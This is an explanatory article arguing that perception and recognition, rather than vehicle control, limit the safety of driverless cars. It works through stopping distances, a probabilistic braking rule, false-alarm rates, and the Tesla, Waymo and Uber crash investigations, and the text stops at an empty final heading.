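# Perception and common-sense recognition as limits on the safety of driverless cars

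## How a driverless car senses, decides and moves

A driverless car is a road vehicle that uses sensors, computers and software to steer, accelerate and brake without a human driver. The best-known examples are robotaxis. By August 2026, robotaxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, had driven more than 200 million miles with nobody at the wheel, according to the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

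A driverless car has to work out what is around it and move accordingly. Engineers largely understand how to make a car follow a chosen path. A common view holds that recognising what lies in that path is much harder, especially when it is something rare, and that this difficulty limits both how safe driverless cars can become and how convincingly anyone can show that they are safe.

In 1989 a system named ALVINN steered a vehicle along real roads with a neural network that was tiny by today's standards. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, describes an input of 30 by 32 camera pixels and 8 by 32 laser range readings, a middle layer of 29 units, and an output that chose a steering direction from sharp left to sharp right. DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, later held three contests. In 2004 no vehicle got further than about seven miles along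 a 142-mile desert course. In 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. In 2007 six finished the Urban Challenge, driving among other moving cars on the streets of a disused air base. The organisers had supplied the desert routes as lists of GPS points, and even the urban course had no pedestrians or cyclists.

### Driver assistance and automated driving

Many cars on sale today can steer and brake by themselves for long stretches but are not driverless. The usual dividing line comes from SAE International, an engineers' association that sorts driving features into six levels, 0 to 5. Features up to Level 2 only assist the driver. For these levels, the SAE chart *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022) states that "you are driving", even if your feet are off the pedals. A Level 2 driver must watch the road the whole time and be ready to take over with or without warning, according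 to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*.

From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the complete driving task. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) reserves the term "automated driving system" for these levels. At Level 3, a person must still take the wheel when the car prompts them to. At Level 4, nobody has to as long as the car stays within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its developer intends it to drive. A domain might be traffic jams on freeways or a single neighbourhood in good weather. Level 5 has no such limits. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* says that a developer that states a level and a domain is in effect promising the public what the feature can do.

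The distinction matters for evidence as well as for liability. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes supervised systems, including Tesla's, that can complete a whole city trip while the driver only watches. If such a car misreads a scene, the driver may brake and prevent a crash, so the error does not appear in crash statistics. The crash record therefore reflects the combined performance of the car and the driver. Waymo argues that driving with nobody at the wheel exposes situations that a human supervisor would handle without noticing. The company has a commercial interest in making this argument, but the reasoning is sound.

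### One braking event, stage by stage

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h along a city street on a dry day when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 25 metres ahead.

A driverless car first senses its surroundings with cameras, lidar and radar. Cameras record colour and texture, so they are used to read traffic lights and signs, but a single image gives distance only indirectly. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar does something similar with radio waves, but it also measures how fast the gap to an object is closing and keeps working in rain and fog. Waymo (2026) describes how its sixth generation of sensors combines different kinds of data: short-range lidars add accurate distances to what the cameras record, lidar and radar fill in when dirt or glare spoils the picture, and microphones pick up sirens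 before the emergency vehicle comes into view. The car must still identify objects such as pedestrians from the resulting pixels, points and radio echoes.

Perception turns these signals into a description of the car's surroundings. It groups the points and pixels that belong together, assigns each group a class, and estimates its position and velocity. For example, it might identify a pedestrian 25 metres ahead, at the left edge of the lane, walking right at 1.5 metres per second. It also marks where the road surface is free. A separate localisation step places the car on a map.

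The prediction system forecasts where everything on that list will be over the next few seconds. An object's class matters a lot because a pedestrian can stop within a step, while a cyclist needs more distance. The forecast usually contains several possible paths with a probability for each. For example, a pedestrian crossing the lane will probably keep going but may freeze or step back.

The planning stage uses the forecasts, the map and the route to set a path and the car's speed at every moment along it. Here the plan might be to stay in the lane and stop within 16 metres of where the brakes take hold, which means slowing by about 6 metres per second every second. The control stage then converts the plan into brake pressure and steering angle, and corrects both as the car slows.

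Each stage uses the output of the stage before it. If perception had classed the pedestrian as part of the van, planning would have drawn a path straight past the van, and control would have followed it. Kapse gives a misread traffic light as the standard example of an error that passes from one stage to the next.

### End-to-end models

Some developers have stopped building the stages separately. In an end-to-end model, one network takes in sensor data and outputs a driving path or, in some designs, steering and pedal commands. Nebot and Berrio Perez explain that the stages merge during training, when the gap between the model's output and good driving becomes an error signal that passes back through every layer to the raw input. The network thus develops its own intermediate descriptions of a scene, based on what helps with driving. In a modular system, an engineer chooses those descriptions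 in advance, typically a box and a class label for each object, and the rest of the scene does not reach the planner.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls the term "end-to-end" overloaded. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo prefers to use it for a way of training. He is quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* as saying, "You can still have modules and train things end-to-end." Waymo's own network fits that description, according to the company's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Error signals pass through the whole network during training, but it still outputs explicit representations of objects. A separate layer checks each proposed path before the car follows it. Tesla went further in 2024 and replaced its hand-written driving code with a single network.

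A model that merges the stages still has to recognize objects. To brake for a pedestrian but not for the pedestrian's shadow, it must distinguish the two somewhere in its layers. When it fails to, engineers may have no list of objects to inspect.

### Why control is the better understood part

The motion of a car obeys equations that engineers have trusted for a long time. Zhou, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction*, write one for the change in a car's speed. Without its cornering term it is

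$$\dot{v} = \frac{F - C_d v^2 - F_{rr}}{m} + \Delta$$

where $F$ is the force of the tyres along the road (negative under braking), $C_d v^2$ the air drag, $F_{rr}$ the rolling resistance and $m$ the mass. The last term, $\Delta$, stands for everything the model leaves out, and the method assumes a known limit on its size.

The controller compares the measured speed with the planned speed two hundred times a second. It applies the force given by the equation, plus a correction that depends on the remaining error. At 50 km/h the car travels 7 centimetres between corrections. In simulation, the speed error stayed within the intended limit of 0.05 metres per second, even though the road's friction coefficient varied from 0.2 to 1.05 and the controller had to estimate it while driving. This limit is also a complete requirement, so anyone can test whether a controller meets it.

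A driverless car can correct its movement more reliably than its perception, largely because it can measure errors in its movement. A controller can reduce the gap between planned and actual speed without identifying the cause, such as a headwind or a worn brake pad. But no instrument on board measures whether an object labelled "pedestrian" is really a pedestrian. A closer view may correct an early mistake, but by then the car has less distance in which to respond.

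Waymo fits its cars with a second braking system and a second steering motor, which take over if the first ones fail. Engineers can duplicate perception too, but *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), a proposal for monitoring automated vehicles as they drive, notes that the system must still determine which of two perception paths matches the surroundings.

#### A stopping distance in numbers

To stop, a car must get rid of its kinetic energy, $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$. On a level road, friction can supply a force of at most $\mu m g$, where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road and $g$ is 9.81 m/s². Setting the energy equal to force times distance makes the mass cancel. Adding the distance that the car covers during a delay $t$ before the brakes take hold gives

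$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

On a slope, the gradient is added to $\mu$ in the denominator, as in the Danish road standards that Trafitec's *Braking distance, friction and behaviour* (2024) reproduces.

A car moving at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, travels about 7 metres in half a second, the delay assumed here for everything from sensing to brake pressure. *Design of Lightweight Driver-Assistance System for Safe Driving in Electric Vehicles* gives a friction coefficient of about 0.7 in normal weather and 0.4 on a wet road. HPWizard's web page *Tire friction and rolling resistance coefficients*, a weaker source, lists 0.20 for hard-packed snow and 0.10 for ice.

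| Surface | Friction | Braking distance | Total with 0.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 0.7 | 14 m | 21 m |
| Wet road | 0.4 | 25 m | 32 m |
| Hard-packed snow | 0.2 | 49 m | 56 m |
| Ice | 0.1 | 98 m | 105 m |

On the dry road the car can stop 4 metres short of the pedestrian. If it takes a second longer to identify what it has detected, the total delay is 1.5 seconds, the same as the Transport Research Laboratory's average for human thinking time, reported in Brake's *New figures show Highway Code falls short on stopping distances*. The car then covers 21 metres before the brakes take hold, has 4 metres left, and hits the pedestrian at about 42 km/h. Better brakes and tyres could not make up for the delay, because raising friction from 0.7 to a near-perfect 1.0 would save only 4 metres, while the extra second adds 14.

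#### Where control reaches its limits

The table also shows that on ice no controller can stop the car in 25 metres from 50 km/h. This is because, according to a volume from National Academies Press, the tyres' grip on snow and ice can be no stronger than the layer on the road, which shears away under them. Standing water can lift a tyre off the road, and according to The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, brakes may work less well after the car has driven through deep water.

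The car also doesn't know the friction exactly. Zhou and colleagues cite experiments in which a conventional controller needed the friction value to within about 2% when the tyres were at the edge of their grip. Beyond that edge the tyres slide, and the equations for normal driving no longer apply. *Diffusion-Residual Model Predictive Steering Control for Vehicle Stabilization* (2026) finds a similar weakness in steering, where a controller with a fixed and mistaken model of the tyres or road aims for the wrong amount of turn. The practical remedy is to slow down before reaching ice or water. To do that, the car has to detect it from a distance, so this limit of control is partly a problem of recognition.

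The Highway Code tells drivers to choose a speed at which they can stop well within the distance they "can see to be clear". A programmer can turn most of that rule into the formula above, but there is no formula for "clear".

### The argument in premises

The claim that recognition is the limiting factor can now take the form of an argument.

1. Control has an exact specification: engineers can state what it must do and measure whether it does it.
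2. Recognition has no such specification.
3. Rare cases carry much of the risk that remains.
4. Nobody can test all the rare cases in advance.
5. Therefore recognition limits both the safety of driverless cars and the proof of that safety.

Control and recognition differ in how engineers write their requirements. Nobody has a formula for which pixels count as a pedestrian, so developers use examples instead. *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (2023) holds that only samples can serve as requirements for perception, and *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) describes the training data as an implicit specification without mathematical precision. The practitioners whom Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* struggled to specify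 requirements upfront and fell back on scenarios and operational design domains.

The claim that recognition has no specification may be too strong. In *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, Czarnecki and Salay (2019) say that a specification for pedestrian detection should give a detection range for each scenario, and bounds on uncertainty and timing, across variations in lighting, clothing and occlusion. These quantities can be measured, but it is hard to know that the list of variations is complete. The defensible claim is therefore that recognition has no complete specification.

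Edge cases are objects, events or combinations that are scarce in the training data or missing from it. Developers can train and test on ordinary traffic until it causes few failures, so unusual situations account for a growing share of the danger. Testing for these situations on the road requires a great deal of driving. *Connected Dependability Cage* cites an estimate that validating a motorway driving function may take 6.62 billion kilometres. Waymo's 200 million miles, about 320 million kilometres, are roughly a twentieth of that.

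Besides the four premises, the conclusion needs the unstated assumption that rare cases are dangerous mainly because the car misreads them. A car could also recognise an unusual scene correctly and then choose the wrong action.

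## Telling dangerous objects from harmless ones

A driverless car can make three kinds of error about an object. It can fail to detect it, misclassify it, or identify it correctly but misjudge what a collision with it would do. Better sensors help mostly with the first kind of error and may not help at all with the last.

| Object | Is something there? | What is it? | Would hitting it matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
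| Plastic bag | Usually clear at close range | Easy to confuse with something solid | No |
| Cardboard box | Clear | Clear | Depends on the contents |
| Tyre fragment | Hard to tell at a distance | Hard to tell at a distance | Often |
| Overhead sign | Clear | Clear to a camera, unclear to radar | No, the car passes underneath |
| Truck across the road | Clear to an attentive person | Hard for software that learnt trucks from behind | Yes, often fatally |

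A cardboard box is the clearest example of the difference between recognising an object and knowing whether it is dangerous. A camera can detect the box and a classifier can label it, but neither cameras nor lidar can show whether it is full. Fraunhofer's *Where driverless cars still have some catching up to do* contrasts an empty plastic bag with a heavy package and adds a worse possibility, that the car fails to recognise a person carrying a large box as a person.

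Developers usually score a vision system on whether its labels are correct. In *Computer vision is badly defined*, Apperceptive argues that they should ask whether the labels are useful for driving. "Cardboard box" could be a correct label, but the planner would still lack information about whether the box is dangerous to hit.

An overhead sign can appear to radar to stand in the car's path where the road dips or crests a hill, as New Atlas reported of Tesla's system in 2016. The strength of a radar echo is also a poor guide to danger. Metal reflects radar strongly, and Tesla warned that a soda can's concave bottom "can appear to be a large and dangerous object", according to Fortune (2016), while radar detects wood and plastic poorly.

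Whether an object is dangerous also depends on the vehicle. *Verti-Arena* (2025), which describes a test ground for off-road robots, notes that some vehicles can cross boulders and steep hills that others cannot. On a road, a truck may pass safely over a piece of tyre that would throw a motorcyclist.

A vehicle could avoid the problem by reacting to everything in its way. *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* (2025) proposes this for trains, arguing that obstacle classification by machine learning is not yet ready for licensing. The method represents every obstacle as a cube with edges of 0.5 to 3 metres, and the train responds to the cube whatever the object is. A car following this policy would brake for every large plastic bag. It would also ignore many bricks and tyre fragments because they are smaller than the smallest cube.

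### The braking rule

Since a car is often unsure what lies ahead, it has to act on probabilities. Let $p$ be the probability that an object is dangerous. Let $M$ be the cost of a miss, here driving into a dangerous object, and $F$ the cost of a false alarm, here braking for a harmless one. Assume for the moment that correct decisions cost nothing. A car that keeps going then has an expected cost of $pM$, and a car that brakes has an expected cost of $(1-p)F$. Braking is the cheaper choice when

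$$(1-p)F < pM$$

Adding $pF$ to both sides gives $F < p(F+M)$, and so the rule is to brake when

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If failing to brake for a dangerous object is 1,000 times as bad as braking for a harmless one, the car should brake whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. It should therefore brake even for an object that is 99.8% likely to be harmless.

The same rule applies to the cardboard box. Suppose that one box in twenty is heavy and the rest are empty, and that hitting a heavy one does 200 times as much harm as braking unnecessarily. The threshold for braking is then about 0.5%, and the probability that a box is heavy is 5%, so the car should brake for every box. This would change only if the car had evidence about the contents, not if it labeled boxes more accurately.

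If the car detects an object late, braking may prevent only a fraction $r$ of the harm, which raises the threshold to $F/(F+rM)$. With $r = 0.1$, the threshold in the first example goes from 0.1% to about 1%. A truck close behind raises $F$, since a needless stop could cause a rear-end crash. The car can also slow gently before it brakes hard. This does little harm if the object is harmless, so it makes sense at a much lower probability of danger.

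The harder problem is to quantify the harms $M$ and $F$. $M$ may include a death, and $F$ may include passengers losing patience and drivers switching the system off.

### Why most alarms are false

Harmless objects vastly outnumber dangerous ones, and this defeats even a very accurate classifier. The figures in the following example are illustrative.

A car judges ten objects per kilometre, counting bags, leaves, signs, shadows and patches of tar. One in 10,000 is dangerous. Over 100,000 kilometres the car judges a million objects, of which 100 are dangerous. Its classifier is right 99.9% of the time about both kinds. It therefore catches nearly all of the 100 dangerous objects, but it also raises an alarm for 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is about 1,000 false alarms. The probability that an alarm is genuine is

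$$\frac{0.999 \times 0.0001}{0.999 \times 0.0001 + 0.001 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.09$$

About ten out of eleven alarms are false, and the car brakes for nothing once every 100 kilometres.

Under the braking rule, the car should still brake at each alarm as long as a miss does more than ten times as much harm as a false alarm. So the car should not ignore alarms merely because most of them are false. But braking for false alarms makes the car unpleasant to ride in and gives designers a strong motive to require more evidence before the car reacts.

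Designers can get stronger evidence of a hazard by requiring two sensors to agree. Suppose that a camera and a radar each miss 5% of dangerous objects and each raise false alarms for 1% of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent. If the car brakes only when both detect a hazard, the false-alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, but the miss rate rises from 5% to 9.75%. If it brakes when either one does, the miss rate falls to 0.25%, but the false-alarm rate rises to 1.99%. A second sensor gives designers more options, but they still have to decide which error to accept.

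At a stricter setting, the classifier from the first example might raise an alarm for only 0.001% of harmless objects but miss 20% of dangerous ones.

| Per million objects | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous objects missed | 0.1 | 20 |
| Needless braking events | 1,000 | 10 |
| Total cost | $0.1M + 1{,}000F$ | $20M + 10F$ |

The strict setting does less harm overall only if a miss is less than about 50 times as bad as a false alarm. A collision at speed seems far worse than that, but an attentive driver can prevent most misses from ending in one. Suppose a false alarm does harm $F$ and a collision does $1{,}000F$. With nobody watching, the sensitive setting does about $1{,}100F$ of harm in total and the strict one about $20{,}000F$. If an attentive driver rescues 99 misses out of 100, the average harm of a miss falls to $10F$, and the totals fall to about $1{,}000F$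 for the sensitive setting and $210F$ for the strict one.

Suppressing reactions can thus be reasonable in a driver-assistance system, as long as the driver is watching. Two fatal crashes in Florida show the danger when the driver is not watching.

### Two trucks across the road

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph near Williston, Florida, when an oncoming truck turned left across its path. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off the roof and killed the driver. The sky was clear and the road was dry. Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, was steering and holding the speed.

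The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found no record that the car's automation had identified the truck (*Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, 2017). The car did not slow down, warn the driver or apply the emergency brakes.

The car was physically capable of stopping in time. By the stopping formula, a car at 74 mph on a dry road needs about 100 metres, even with half a second's delay and the slight downhill slope at Williston. The truck should have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds, or about 230 metres of travel, according to *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), a report by NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator. The truck did not block the lane for all of that time, but a system that recognised the turn early would have had room to stop.

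Tesla designed the emergency braking for rear-end crashes. According to the NTSB, the system was meant to detect slow, stopped or decelerating vehicles ahead in the same lane. With the cruise control on, it could also brake for an object the camera could not classify as a vehicle, but only if both the camera and the radar detected the object.

Neither the car's camera nor its radar was suited to detecting the side of a trailer. NHTSA found that the camera's processor classified objects using a large set of images of vehicles from the rear, so it did not count the side of a trailer as a "true" target. The radar was meant to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car, but the trailer was crossing the road. NHTSA adds in a footnote that Tesla and its competitors designed their classification algorithms to avoid braking for false positives.

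Other manufacturers had made the same choice. NHTSA surveyed a dozen of them, and none had designed emergency braking for crossing traffic in models up to 2016. When the agency drove a Tesla and a Mercedes at an artificial vehicle crossing the track, neither car responded effectively. An industry project that reported in 2011 had already left out crossing traffic, partly because of "the difficulty in balancing" useful braking against false activations. NHTSA therefore found that the system in the Williston crash had performed as designed and was not defective.

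The design depended on an attentive driver, but this driver was not paying attention. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds in that time. It displayed seven visual warnings, six of which were followed by a chime. The driver's last action was to set the cruising speed to 74 mph, almost two minutes before the crash. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It added that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the driver disengage for long periods.

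The Williston crash is therefore good evidence of the danger of suppressing reactions. It is weaker evidence that the technology of the time could not recognise a truck, because the system was not designed to recognise one from the side. The 2011 project suggests that doing so without many false alarms would have been difficult.

Four months after the crash, Tesla announced that radar would become Autopilot's main sensor. The system would have to recognize that objects such as soda cans and overhead signs were harmless. Needless braking would "at best be very annoying and at worst cause injury", the company said, as quoted in ITPro's *How Tesla's Autopilot radar will now learn from human drivers*. At first the cars would only record the positions of signs, bridges and other stationary objects. Each car would compare when it would have braked with what its driver did. If several cars passed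 an object safely, Tesla would add it to a list of places where the radar echo was harmless. In places not on the list, according to New Atlas, a car would gradually brake harder as the threat became more certain.

This plan closely follows the logic of the braking rule, with a mild response at low probability and a stronger one later. But the list of harmless places helps only with fixed objects, and an entry for an overhead sign must not make the car ignore a truck stopped underneath it.

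On 1 March 2019, another Tesla drove under a trailer in Delray Beach, Florida. The Model 3 was travelling at 69 mph when a truck pulled out of a private driveway and crossed the highway at about 11 mph. The driver, who died in the crash, neither braked nor swerved, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*.

The driver of a Tesla Model 3 switched on Autopilot about ten seconds before a fatal crash, according to MIT Technology Review's *Tesla's Model 3 Autopilot mode was activated seconds before a fatal crash*. The car did not detect his hands on the wheel for just under eight seconds before the impact. Truckinginfo's *NTSB Findings Suggest Tesla's Autonomous Control Activated During Fatal Crash* reports that preliminary data and video showed no evasive manoeuvre by the driver or the system.

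The NTSB again cited the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's overreliance on automation. This time it also criticised Tesla for failing to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, and the regulator for having no method of checking such limits. These findings do not explain why the car failed to react to the trailer. The Delray Beach crash closely resembled the one in Williston almost three years earlier, but the resemblance is not enough to conclude that the same gap in classification caused it.

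### The record on needless braking

In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into false alarms, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), after 354 complaints that Tesla cars had braked on the highway for no reason. Many owners called the fault "phantom braking". The agency estimated that 416,000 cars might have the problem, and later raised the figure to 695,000.

NHTSA closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without acting against Tesla, according to its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026). By then the agency had received 1,182 complaints, and Tesla's records brought the total to about 25,900, not counting duplicates. It identified no collisions. Typically, the car slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, often on a sunny road with shadows across it. Braking that slows a car by 15 mph in two seconds is a little over half as hard as the emergency braking for the pedestrian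 behind the parked van. Drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator.

Some of the complaint data coincided with Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. That would fit the calculation for two sensors, since a car without radar has one fewer way to check the camera's output. In February and March 2022, Tesla released software updates meant to reduce the problem. NHTSA counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Complaints tended to rise with publicity, so they are an imperfect measure of how often the cars braked.

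In this record, $F$ looks small. Thousands of needless slowdowns led to no known crash, while two failures to react killed two people. But these cars had drivers. A passenger in the back of a robotaxi can't press the accelerator, and a car that stops completely is a greater hazard to the traffic behind than one that loses 15 mph. NHTSA closed the case partly because the cars had neither stopped nor left their lanes, and it stated that the closure was not a finding that no defect exists.

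The regulator has meanwhile continued to examine misses, opening a further investigation in March 2026 into collisions in poor visibility. It covers an estimated 3.2 million Teslas equipped with the company's supervised Full Self-Driving system. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the suspected fault is that the system does not detect when its own view has deteriorated and so fails to warn the driver properly. A car with this fault has difficulty applying the braking rule, because it may calculate a low value of $p$ when glare has hidden an object as well as when the road is clear.

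### A utility pole with a low damage score

Waymo's cars have no driver to rescue a miss, and they estimate the consequences of a collision explicitly. On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car was pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona, when it hit a wooden utility pole. Nobody was hurt, and the car suffered some damage. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) explains that such a collision could occur if four conditions held together:

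1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
2. The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
3. The pole was in the car's intended path, for example while the car was pulling over.
4. There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have reacted to and avoided.

Waymo does not define the damage score in the report, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm a collision would do. A car needs an estimate like this to drive through blowing leaves or over a plastic bag. In the braking rule, the score concerns $M$ as well as $p$. If the car estimates that a collision would do almost no harm, it will not brake, no matter how certain it is that something is there.

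The software had evidently detected the pole, since it can score only what it has detected, but it underestimated how serious a collision would be. Waymo did not explain the low score. The software may have mistaken the pole for something soft, or identified it correctly and still scored it wrongly. A car at low speed can steer around a pole or stop within a few metres, so control was not the problem.

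The four conditions also suggest that the remaining danger does not come only from rare objects. Utility poles are among the most common objects beside a road, but this combination of conditions was rare. The conditions do not occur independently. In an alley without kerbs, a pole may well stand on the drivable surface with nothing around it, and a car has to pull in close to the side to stop. Multiplying the separate probabilities of the four conditions would therefore underestimate how likely the collision was.

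Waymo dealt with two of the conditions by changing the software to respond better to poles and similar permanent objects, and by adding hard road edges to the map near them. All 672 cars covered by the recall had both changes by 6 June, sixteen days after the crash. NHTSA's *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2024) summarised the fault by saying that the system "could fail to avoid a pole or similar object".

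The map change counts against the view that safety must wait for better recognition, because a car with the road's edge on its map does not have to identify what stands beyond it. The map can also protect the car if the damage score is wrong again. But this works only for objects that were there when somebody made the map. A box that fell off a truck this morning is not on the map, so the car has to assess it from what its sensors detect.

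### Debris on the road

Debris like that box contributed to more than 50,000 crashes, 10,000 injuries and 125 deaths a year in the United States between 2011 and 2014, according to AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety figures cited in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025). These crashes involved human drivers, so people find debris difficult too.

Much of the difficulty comes from distance. At 110 km/h, a car with half a second's delay needs about 83 metres to stop on a dry road and about 134 metres on a wet one. If its camera has 2,048 pixels across a 60-degree view, a tyre fragment 30 centimetres wide spans about four pixels at 134 metres. That may be enough to show that something differs from the surrounding asphalt, but probably not whether it is rubber, cardboard or a shadow. If the car waits for a better view on a wet road, it can no longer stop in time.

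Ewen, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *Telescope*, built a detector that resamples the camera image to make better use of the few pixels that a distant object occupies. They measured its mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding objects and penalises false detections. For objects more than 250 metres away, the score rose 76%, from 0.185 for the best earlier method to 0.326. That is still low, and heavy trucks at highway speed need to detect objects more than 500 metres away. The score also covers distant objects in general, including vehicles, which are much larger than most debris.

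Until recently, developers also lacked data for such distances. Earlier datasets concentrated on cities and contained few labelled objects beyond 100 to 200 metres. *TruckDrive* (2026) provides about 165,000 labelled frames from highways, with lidar that reaches 400 metres and camera images in which objects more than 1,000 metres away are labelled. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* adds high-resolution lidar data for detecting unexpected objects, a task previously tested mainly on camera images.

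Most of this work is about detecting whether an object is present. LostAndFound, an established collection of 112 videos from the Stuttgart area, contains 37 types of small obstacle, such as cargo and traffic cones. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) points out that another collection covers 31 types but labels them all "obstacle". A detector can therefore earn a perfect score on it without distinguishing a brick from a paper bag.

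The collections also differ in where the objects lie. According to *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025), objects in LostAndFound are mostly in the middle of the road, while those in a lidar collection tend to be near the edge. A good result on one collection may therefore not carry over to another. Very small obstacles are frequent in all the collections the paper compares, so the benchmarks do at least test obstacles that are hard to detect.

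A few researchers have also begun to grade the danger. *Safety4DM* (2026), a system that uses a vision-language model to describe road hazards, assigns an obstacle to one of three risk levels by how much of the lane's width it blocks. Less than a quarter is level 1, up to two thirds is level 2, and anything more is level 3. These limits are easy to measure and check, and a planner can use them to judge whether there is room to drive around the object. However, the grade doesn't depend on weight, so a large empty box can get a higher grade than a concrete block half its width.

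## How a wrong label leads to a wrong forecast of motion

Debris mostly stays where it is, so a planner needs little more than its position, size and approximate hardness. People and vehicles move, and the danger they pose depends on where they will be when the car arrives. The car therefore has to forecast their motion as well as detect them, and the forecast depends heavily on how it has labelled them.

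Suppose a driverless car detects something upright and about two metres long, 40 metres ahead in the lane to its left. If the object is a bicycle, it will probably follow its lane, and if it is a parked car, it will stay where it is. The driverless car can pass either one. But a person pushing a bicycle across the road may be in front of the car two seconds later. Even a position accurate to the centimetre would not show whether the car needs to slow down. Measuring the object's motion would, but that takes time.

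### How a car tracks an object

A single lidar sweep or camera frame shows where things are but not how they are moving. Radar measures how fast a gap is closing, which says little about someone walking across the car's path. The car has to work out the rest by tracking, which usually goes like this:

1. The sensors deliver a new set of detections several times a second.
2. The tracker estimates where each object it already knows about should be by now, and matches the new detections to those positions.
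3. It compares the matched positions over time to estimate the object's speed and heading.
4. A classifier gives the object a label, or revises the old one.
5. The prediction system combines the label with the motion history to produce one or more likely paths.

A longer history gives a much better estimate of speed. Suppose a pedestrian walks at 1.4 metres per second, and a sensor measures their position ten times a second with a typical error of 10 centimetres. The pedestrian moves 14 centimetres between measurements, but the errors in the two positions also combine to about 14 centimetres, so the estimated speed could be wrong by as much as the walking speed. Using two positions a second apart reduces the error to a tenth of that. If a tracker discards one second of history, its speed estimate can become too poor to show whether a pedestrian crossing the road is moving.

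The system that Uber was testing in 2018 discarded an object's tracking history when the object's label changed. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", then used the label to assign a goal. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane had the goal of following that lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the software assumed it would stay still and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk also had no goal, but the software could forecast a path from the person's observed speed if the label "pedestrian" persisted.

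Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions to forecast its path. This has some logic, since a sudden change of label can mean that the tracker has confused two objects. But it also left the software with the least information about the motion of the objects that were hardest to identify.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 fitted with this system was driving at about 45 mph along North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. A 49-year-old woman was walking a bicycle across the road ahead, away from any crosswalk. The road was dry and lit by street lights. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the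 software classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stays still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between still and along the left lane | None |
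| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency, holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert, plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | Safety driver takes the wheel |

The software detected her in plenty of time but never labelled her a pedestrian. Each new label erased her history, and without a history the software usually predicted that she would stay still. Several times before the last 1.5 seconds, the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" lasted long enough for the software to rebuild a little history. Each time, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, because that was the goal it assigned to vehicles and bicycles. Keeping her history might therefore not have been enough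 by itself. The software also did not account for people crossing the road between crosswalks.

Pedestrians often cross midblock. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, its safety drivers reported meeting pedestrians who crossed this way, and their training covered it. The designers had left out an ordinary event, so the crossing, at least, did not make the Tempe crash an edge case. Midblock crossings still lead to collisions. In January 2026, according to the NTSB, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old who was crossing midblock near a school in Santa Monica, California.

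#### The missing second

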